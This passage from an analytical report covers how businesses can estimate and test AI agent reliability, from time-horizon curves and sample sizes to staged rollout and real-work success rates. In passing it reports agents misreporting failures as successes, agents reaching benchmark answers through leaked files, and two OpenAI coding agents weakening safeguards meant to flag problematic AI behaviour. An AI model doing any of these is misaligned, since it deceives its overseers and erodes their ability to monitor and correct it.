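The last column compares disputes of each length with disputes ten minutes shorter. The agent rarely fails plain disputes but fails most of the tangled ones at any length beyond half an hour, so almost all its successes on long disputes come from the plain ones. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the hazard falls by three quarters over two hours.

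Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, noting that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved that a suitable mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can exactly reproduce any logistic curve of METR's kind with b at or below 1. With a slope of 0.6, b is 0.87. Zhao also shows that such a curve is compatible with any shape within tasks from b upwards. The hazard within each task could therefore fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply, and METR's curve would look the same. Likewise, a Weibull shape of 0.6 across tasks shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6.

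If the hazard falls because the disputes are a mixture of plain and tangled ones, the shop gains by telling them apart. At the usual prices, the agent could handle plain disputes of up to about 28 minutes alone, but tangled ones would need a reviewer or a person even at ten minutes. If the shop went by the overall success rate of 89.5% on ten-minute disputes, it would keep the reviewer for all of them.

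### What repeated runs reveal

Running an agent several times on the same task separates the explanations better. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs on tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both will succeed half the time. METR's data are a long way towards the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent and the success rates on METR's curve were correct.

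In Zhao's model, repeated runs also indicate whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. If the hazard is constant, four runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of an equally tricky four-hour task, so the length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary T50. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary T50 was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times that length. Doubling the length of a task therefore seems to add more risk than running it twice, as it would if the hazard rose during the task.

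Zhao's analysis of METR's published runs found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. The main analysis suggested that it rises for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten.

All of this assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a model multiplies a number by one value, adds another and repeats. In the first experiment, the 24-step chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step chain. The small model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, on chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

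Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which the model had to search at each step. Long tasks in METR's suite may also come with more material to read from the start. If so, the risk of failure on long tasks would be higher from the first minute, and results recorded only at the end would not show whether the risk started high or rose during the task.

The same experiments recorded errors step by step, so Zhao could also examine individual runs without that assumption. On at least some of the chains, errors built up faster in the second half than in the first. The models were small and the task was not one for agents, so we can't infer much about a refund agent from the size of the effect. But the experiments do resolve the apparent contradiction, because an agent can become less reliable as a run goes on even when a curve drawn across many tasks shows a falling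 hazard.

### Errors in the horizons themselves

Even T50 is only a rough estimate. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's T50 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Under a constant hazard, that interval would put T99 between about 1.6 and 18 minutes, and doubt about which curve is right adds further uncertainty. The intervals used to span a factor of about two in each direction, but they widened as models began solving most of the tasks.

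METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. But a systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

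The estimated rate of improvement varied much less, with the doubling time of the horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that lengthens all the horizons by the same proportion doesn't affect their growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would affect it.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the time it takes people. They refitted the results of 26 models with a curve that could bend, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's straight-line assumption. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to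 five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch covers the task lengths that matter to the shop. Under METR's logistic, an agent with a T50 of 16 hours fails 4.7% of half-hour tasks and 0.5% of two-minute tasks. If those tasks are about equally hard, the failure rate should fall much less, and giving the agent shorter jobs would do little to make it reliable. This is an inference from the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian's curves improved the fit mainly for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models they nearly coincide with the standard curve.

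They do not dispute the exponential trend, and they find that the time a task takes a human predicts its difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole. But they cite METR's own finding that the link is weak for questions about videos, and work by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Refunds resemble METR's programming tasks even less than they resemble ordinary office work, so a shop should treat a success rate estimated from a horizon as a rough first guess, which also doesn't measure how agents perform outside tests.

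### How far T99 lags behind T50

METR's original paper found that T50 had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, T50 grows about tenfold in a year.

Measuring this growth is becoming difficult. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the longest available tasks take people about 30 hours, and longer ones may not follow the same line. A doubling time estimated near the top of the scale depends heavily on a few long tasks.

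If the pace continues and the hazard is constant, T99 will reach T50's current length in about 22 months. Under a constant hazard, T50 is 69 times T99, so T99 has to double about 6.1 times (log2(69)), at 3.6 months per doubling. With the old doubling time of seven months, it would take 43 months, which Ord rounded to four years.

| Curve | Doublings between T99 and T50 | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
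|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| METR's logistic, slope 0.6 | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 10.2 | 37 months | 71 months |

For example, if an agent succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks today, a successor would succeed on 99% of them in about two to three years. The shop needs only 97.2%, which would take 17 months under a constant-hazard model, 21 under a logistic model and 28 under a Weibull model.

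These lags assume that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. There is some evidence for this. In METR's original data, T50 doubled every 212 days and T80 every 213, and METR expects higher success rates to show a similar trend. Ord noted that the Weibull shape had changed little as models improved, while the hazard fell at all lengths. But nobody has measured a trend in T99. Failures at that level may have different causes, such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tools, and may not become rarer as quickly as models become able to do longer tasks.

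## Testing whether an agent meets its threshold

A time horizon gives the shop only a rough estimate of how often its agent will get refunds right. To find out whether the agent gets at least 97.2% right, the shop has to test it on the shop's own refunds and count the failures. Before anyone sees a result, the shop should set the threshold, the number of cases to test and the number of failures it will accept. Otherwise, a manager who has already promised savings may see a 4% failure rate and decide that it is good enough.

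### How many cases the test needs

At an error cost of $200, the shop can drop its reviewer if the agent fails on no more than one refund in 36, or about 2.8%. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independent cases all succeed is (1 − q)^n. An agent that fails on exactly one refund in 36 has slightly less than a 5% chance of getting through 107 cases without a failure. If the shop's agent manages it, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 2.8%. In general, the number of cases is

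n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

which is about 3/q when failures are rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying software, uses this shortcut to show that proving a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

If an error costs $2,000, the agent can fail on at most one refund in 396, and the test needs 1,185 cases without a failure. Each failure during the test increases the number of cases needed.

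| Failures during the test | Cases needed if an error costs $200 | Cases needed if an error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 1,185 |
| 1 | 169 | 1,877 |
| 2 | 225 | 2,491 |
| 3 | 277 | 3,069 |

An agent with a true success rate of 99% no longer needs a reviewer, but it has only a 34% chance of passing the shortest test, which requires 107 cases without a failure. If the shop uses 380 cases and accepts up to five failures, the same agent passes about 82% of the time, and an agent at the threshold still passes less than 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control software trained by trial and error, likewise finds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold.

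The shop has to choose one row of the table in advance. If it instead starts with 107 cases, then extends the test to 169 after one failure and to 225 after a second, an agent exactly at the threshold gets three chances to pass and will pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

A test can also be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, allows that verdict as well as pass and fail. In its example, the threshold is 85%, but the lower end of the confidence interval after 50 runs is 78.9%, so the result is inconclusive. A shop with that result should keep its reviewer and test more cases.

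Tests of this size reveal almost nothing about rare, very expensive errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful output lowers the odds of the worse rate by only 23%. The shop's $100,000 error is rarer still, so payment limits protect against it better than testing does.

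### Drawing cases from the real workload

The arithmetic holds only if the cases are a random sample of the work the agent will do. The shop could pick 380 at random from all the refund requests of the past three months, including those its employees refused. If it tested only valid claims, an agent that approved every request would get a perfect score. Similarly, when Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times, it needed both questions that required a search and questions that did not. A model that searches for almost everything would score well on a test with only the first kind.

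Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. These are useful while a team is improving an agent, since early changes tend to have large effects, but they are a poor test of whether it is reliable enough to run unsupervised. Fifty clean runs rule out only failure rates above 5.8%, and past failures are not a representative sample of ordinary refunds. A company's existing test cases may also be unrepresentative. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, notes that such cases often do not follow the distribution of real use, a problem that adding more of them doesn't fix.

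### Grading what happened

The shop should grade each run by checking its own payment records for the right amount, order and customer. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of refunds and reports half of those failures as successes, roughly the share Advani found in simulated retail work. If the shop grades by the messages, it will measure a failure rate of 2.5% and pass the agent.

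Even a careful grader misses some failures. If the grader catches four in five, as the shop's reviewer does, an agent that fails on 2.8% of refunds will appear to fail on 2.2%. The shop then needs 134 clean cases instead of 107.

The decisions used to grade the agent may also be wrong. The shop's employees get 2% of refunds wrong, so if the shop treats their past decisions as correct, a perfect agent will seem to fail on 2% of cases. It would have only a 12% chance of handling 107 cases without an apparent failure. When the agent and the employee disagree, a second person should decide which decision was right without knowing which one the agent made. That person should also check some cases where the two agree, in case both made the same mistake.

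Published tests have had worse problems. In tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On CORE-Bench, another agent test, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Anthropic found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the agent more freedom in how to work.

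Other test flaws make agents look better than they are. Princeton's researchers found that agents taking GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, could find the correct answers in a file in their working directory or online. The researchers have since blocked access to both. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested the agent on past refunds while the order records still showed what the employee had decided.

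### Why repeats do not count as new cases

Preparing a case takes a person's time, while rerunning the agent costs a dollar. The shop might therefore prepare 11 refunds and run each one ten times, for 110 runs in total. But if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given refund, the nine extra runs of each refund add no information, and 11 clean cases rule out only failure rates above 24%.

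Runs of the same case are usually similar but not identical. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With ten runs per case and a correlation of 0.5, the shop's 110 runs are equivalent to 20 independent cases.

Chatrath and colleagues therefore count all runs of a case as one case. They apply the same principle to cases that share a patient, a customer or an account, because these may fail together. If one customer with an unusual account sent the shop six refund requests, the shop shouldn't count them as six independent cases.

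Repeats are still useful because they show whether the agent fails on the same refunds each time or on different ones. The shop might run 30 of its cases five times each and the rest once.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. For three attempts, its pass@k is about 98% and its pass^k is 0.75^3, or about 42%.

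The two measures distinguish the agent that always fails on gift-card orders from the one that fails at random, even though both succeed 90% of the time.

| Agent | Success on one attempt | At least one success in four (pass@4) | Four successes in four (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on gift-card orders | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

Only one attempt at each customer's refund takes effect, so the shop should use the single-attempt success rate in its cost formula. Pass@4 would be relevant only if someone could pick out the correct attempt among four before the shop paid. Pass^4 measures whether customers with the same claim get the same answer, and it can be low even when the average refund costs little.

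*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in current models, using 544 questions that people find easy. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

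The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
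| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It does much better because its errors are usually on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes. In most of the families where the top 12 models made errors, just one question caused them. A shop that tests one version of each kind of refund could therefore miss the version that fails.

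These failure rates don't carry over to refunds. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is more worrying for an agent that has to judge photographs of cracked kettles than for one that only reads order records. We also don't know whether people would do better. Human testers got 91% of the original questions right on one try, which was below the best models' scores, but they didn't repeat the questions or try the variants.

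The study also shows that good test cases take a lot of work. The researchers chose 251 families whose original question most people could solve, then discarded 115 of them because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key, variants that changed the task, or grading problems.

### The Princeton framework

A success rate also leaves out how an agent behaves when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is wrong, and how much harm its failures cause. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy, using 12 measures in four groups.

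| Property | How the researchers measure it | What it would mean for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times and compare the outcomes, actions and costs | The same claim gets the same decision |
| Robustness | Compare normal accuracy with accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | A new date format does not change who qualifies |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task, then compare its answer with the result | The agent is less confident about the refunds it gets wrong |
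| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules in the record of each run and rate the harm | The agent does not skip the identity check or pay too much |

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)^2. An agent that succeeds in five of five runs scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its outcome never varies, so a high reliability score cannot replace a high success rate. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

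Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models on tau-bench and GAIA. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved only slightly. The models handled broken tools well but were often sensitive to the wording of a request. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but fail on "end my plan". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and so varies more between runs.

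In late November 2026, the newest models on Princeton's tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three were clearly more accurate than their predecessors. Reliability rose a little on tau-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The tracker has no results yet for GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so it is not known whether the pattern has continued. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each.

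A more accurate model lowers the shop's expected cost even if it is no more consistent, because that cost depends on how many refunds go wrong.

### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

If people will still handle some cases, the organization should test the whole system, including the people. Chatrath and colleagues do this in READY, their method for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy. In their trial on clinical records, each agent gave a confidence level with its answer. A rule accepted answers above a chosen level and sent the rest to a person.

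The researchers randomly split 750 cases in half. They used one half to choose each agent's confidence level, aiming to minimize human review while reaching a target of 76% correct answers plus a margin of five percentage points. They then fixed the rule and tested it on the other half. The arrangement qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of correct answers was at least 76%.

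With GLM-5.2 and people reviewing only 10.9% of cases, the arrangement got an estimated 76.2% right, just above the target, but it failed because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person, so it handled none unsupervised. Across all the targets the researchers tried, 95% of arrangements qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it. The margin helps because a rule that looks best on the cases used to choose it will usually do somewhat worse on new ones.

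A company that adjusts the rule after failing such a test needs new cases to test it again, because the old ones influenced the adjustment.

The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, but did not measure this. They calculated that the arrangement with Claude Sonnet 5 would qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while the one with GPT-5.6-Luna would need 89%. The GPT-5.6-Luna arrangement would therefore fail if reviewers were even slightly worse than assumed. A target of 76% is far below what the shop needs. The trial demonstrates the method but does not show that any of these agents is ready for a hospital.

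### When a test result goes out of date

A test result applies only to the agent, settings, and mix of work tested. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of single tries wrong at its highest reasoning setting and 5.1% at its lowest. A shop that lowered the setting to save a few cents per refund could therefore more than double its failures.

Chatrath and colleagues sort changes by how much work they require. If the price of a review changes, the company can recalculate from its existing results. If it changes the definition of a correct result, it may be able to regrade the old runs. If it changes the model, the tools or the kind of cases, it has to run the agent again.

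The mix of cases can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the agent fails on 20% of gift-card refunds and 1% of the others. When gift cards make up 5% of refunds, it fails on just under 2% overall and can work alone. If gift cards rise to 20% after Christmas, the same agent fails on 4.8% and needs a reviewer again.

The shop can watch for this by auditing a random 100 refunds a week. Suppose it brings the reviewer back whenever an audit finds four or more failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, it will do so unnecessarily about once a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, the shop has about a 74% chance of noticing in the first week. These figures assume that the audit finds every failure, so the auditor should check more carefully than the reviewer did. Anthropic also recommends reading some transcripts every week. Customer complaints help too, but they are sparse and mostly concern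 severe problems.

### Launching in stages

The shop cannot learn everything from past cases, so it should give the agent control gradually. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum standards for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a closed pilot, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service.

After the test on past refunds, the agent can propose a decision on each new refund while employees continue to do the work. This costs little more than $1 per refund, and a mistake by the agent harms nobody. Employees should decide before they see the proposal, because otherwise they might just agree with it. Next, the agent can prepare refunds for an employee to approve. At this stage, the shop saves money if the success rate is above 66%, while collecting more results.

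The agent can then handle a small share of refunds alone. Suppose the shop has 10,000 refunds a month and gives the agent a random 5% of them. If the tests were wrong and the true success rate is only 90%, working without a reviewer costs an extra $10.40 per refund, or $5,200 for the month. Dropping the reviewer for all 10,000 would have cost an extra $104,000. The share has to be random because the agent could do well on the easiest 5% and still do badly on the rest.

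| Stage | Who makes the refund take effect | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Past refunds | Nobody, because the agent works on a copy of the system | At most five failures in 380 cases |
| Proposals on new refunds | An employee, who decides independently | The agent meets the same standard on new requests |
| Reviewed operation | An employee, who approves the agent's work | The agent still meets the standard, allowing for errors the reviewer misses |
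| A random 5% alone | The agent | An audit of 380 refunds finds at most five failures |
| A larger share, then all | The agent | The weekly audits stay below four failures |

The 5% stage is the first in which the agent has to deal with what happens after an unreviewed payment, such as a customer disputing the amount or the bank rejecting the transfer. The shop should keep its reviewers available during this stage so that it can return to reviewed operation the same day if an audit goes badly.

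## How agents perform on real work when left alone

A company has to test an agent on its own cases, but published results from real work can help it decide which tasks are worth testing. Such results are scarce because most companies do not publish how often their agents fail. The most detailed figures come from AI developers whose researchers hand work to agents.

### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

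OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's research and where they fall short. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

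An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), describes the basic method. An AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so percentages from the two editions aren't directly comparable.

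If the November figures also leave out uncertain outcomes, the true rates could be higher or lower. Suppose 460 of 1,000 tasks with a clear outcome succeeded, and another 500 tasks had no clear outcome. The true success rate would be between 31% and 64%, depending on how those 500 turned out. The classifier may also count an error as a success if the researcher has not noticed it yet.

The success rate varies greatly with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs the finished model for users. This is probably partly because a problem in a training run often shows up in readings the agent can see, while a fault in serving code may appear only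 when thousands of people use it at once.

*AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. In the September edition, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. In October, agents alone finished 35% of tasks of that length. If interventions were still as common, the total including tasks with interventions was more than 70%.

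OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate, not only better agents. For example, if watching training runs grew from 20% to 40% of a workload and serving code made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with the same agent. Researchers did use agents much more for monitoring and technical help between January and August, but they also began to delegate more high-level work, which probably lowered the success rate and may have hidden some of the agents' improvement.

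Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and presumably keep for themselves some that they expect it to get wrong. A company that gave an agent every three-hour task should therefore expect a success rate below 46%.

### What a 46% success rate is worth

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours at $150 an hour, so finishing it is worth $450. An agent's run costs $50 and checking the result costs $75. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the check catches every failure, the average gain per attempt is

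0.46 × $450 − $50 − $75 = $82

After a failed attempt, the researcher has spent $125 and still has the whole task to do. Delegating therefore breaks even at a success rate of 125/450, or about 28%. The next table applies the same made-up prices to OpenAI's success rates. The company should drop the check if an uncaught failure costs less, on average, than the amount in the last column.

| Work | Success without help | Gain per attempt with a check | Drop the check if an uncaught failure costs less than |
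|---|---|---|---|
| Watching training runs | 79% | $230.50 | $357 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | $82.00 | $139 |
| Inference and serving code | 25% | −$12.50 | $100 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | −$21.50 | $97 |

At these prices, delegating a three-hour task lost money in March and made money in October, but the case for checking the result barely changed. Skipping the check in October would save $75 per attempt, but a wrong result would go into use in 54% of attempts. Skipping it would therefore save money only if a wrong result cost less than $139 on average, and one that wastes an hour of a colleague's time already costs $150.

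If a wrong result costs $1,000 because a colleague spends most of a day building on it, the company loses an average of $383 on each unchecked attempt. The agent would need to succeed 92.5% of the time before the company could drop the check. Some failures would cost far more than $1,000. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

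Assuming that the check catches every failure is also optimistic, because agents produce more work than anyone can read closely. In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the check catches only four failures in five, about 11% of attempts end in a missed failure, and the $82 gain disappears once each missed failure costs more than about $760.

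However, the sum counts a failed attempt as worthless even if a researcher could rescue it with a short correction. OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents are worth having. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". Both views make sense if agents fail on more than half of long tasks and people can usually spot the failures.

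In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At $50 a run, $2,400 would pay for 48 attempts. If each result took half an hour to check, checking them all would take three working days.

### Work that has to meet an employee's standard

A task can count as a success in OpenAI's data even if the result falls short of what an employer would publish. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has argued for judging models on tasks people regularly do at work, because benchmarks keep running into the same bottlenecks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models performed when Epoch tested them on its own work and graded the results by hand.

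No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

An average grade of 65% does not mean a 65% success rate, because someone still has to finish a report that earns 65% of the marks. For a company that needs employee-level work without review, the success rate in this test was zero for all six models. The rate would be higher under a lower standard, since two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Success rates should therefore be reported with the standard used to define success.

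In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A company therefore can't safely let a model decide whether its own report is good enough to send out without anyone reading it. The test covers one organisation's work, and graders elsewhere might be less strict.

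The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how agents perform on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project only if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark was released, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%.

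Newer models have since replaced all three. Even an agent with a 15.8% success rate can be worth using where checking its work is cheap. If a project is worth $1,000, a run costs $50 and having a designer check the animation costs $20, delegation breaks even at a 7% success rate. Without that check, the client would get something worse than a professional's version about five times out of six.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

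These rates look low beside METR's time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks agents can handle in real research. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, into the METR horizons they imply at 80% success. These horizons were 33 times longer than the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's.

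The gap is even wider for the best models. For the frontier on September 1, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, overshoots the two companies' data by factors of 111 and 114 in Naam's comparison of individual models.

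Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, is also cautious about what agents do inside the company. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check on Naam's 12-minute figure. The calculation below treats the two bands as three-hour and six-hour tasks and draws a logistic curve like METR's through their success rates.

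| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October figure of 17 minutes is close to Naam's 12, given how far the curve is extrapolated beyond the data. Naam's claim about the size of the gap therefore doesn't depend on an unusual reading of OpenAI's numbers.

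Naam attributes the gap mainly to how researchers build benchmarks. A program must be able to score each task as a success or a failure, so benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones common in everyday work. METR has been trying to correct for this. In its November update, it had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

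### How far the objections to Naam hold

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert, because it includes mathematics, which is a particular strength of OpenAI's models and only part of what its researchers delegate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model an overall score of 166 but 164 for software engineering.

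Using the software score would shorten the predicted horizon, but probably not by much. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 overall, four points below GPT-6 Astra. If each point multiplies the horizon by the same amount, two points could explain a factor of 33 only if the four points between those models multiplied the horizon by about 1,000.

The argument holds without the index. METR can reliably measure 50% horizons of up to 16 hours. On its usual curve, an agent at that limit has an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 14 minutes, which is still 16 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

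Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that their data understate what the best agents can do. Epoch's test offers some support for this, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra despite their similar benchmark results. But Fable also failed to meet the employee standard on every task.

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of the company's work, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds when left alone. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detail than OpenAI, and this objection remains open until Anthropic publishes comparable success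 rates.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work. This hardly affects a 50% horizon but matters a great deal at 80%. If one delegated task in five is impossible, an agent must succeed on all the rest to reach 80%.

On the curve drawn from OpenAI's October rates, the 80% horizon is 17 minutes. If one task in ten was impossible, the horizon on the remaining tasks would be 28 minutes, and if one in five was impossible, it would be 46 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of two or three, but most of the gap would remain. A company deciding whether to delegate should still include impossible tasks in its success rate, because it cannot recognise them all in advance and pays for each attempt.

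METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently, since METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, its 12 minutes might be half an hour or more on METR's scale. This difference, some impossible tasks and a better-matched index could together shrink the gap to well below 33, but closing it would require fairly generous values for all of them.

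Naam's claim that the gap is growing has weaker support. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The rough curves for March and October also suggest a growing gap, since the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. But if the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have started at 6 minutes instead of 13 and nearly tripled by October.

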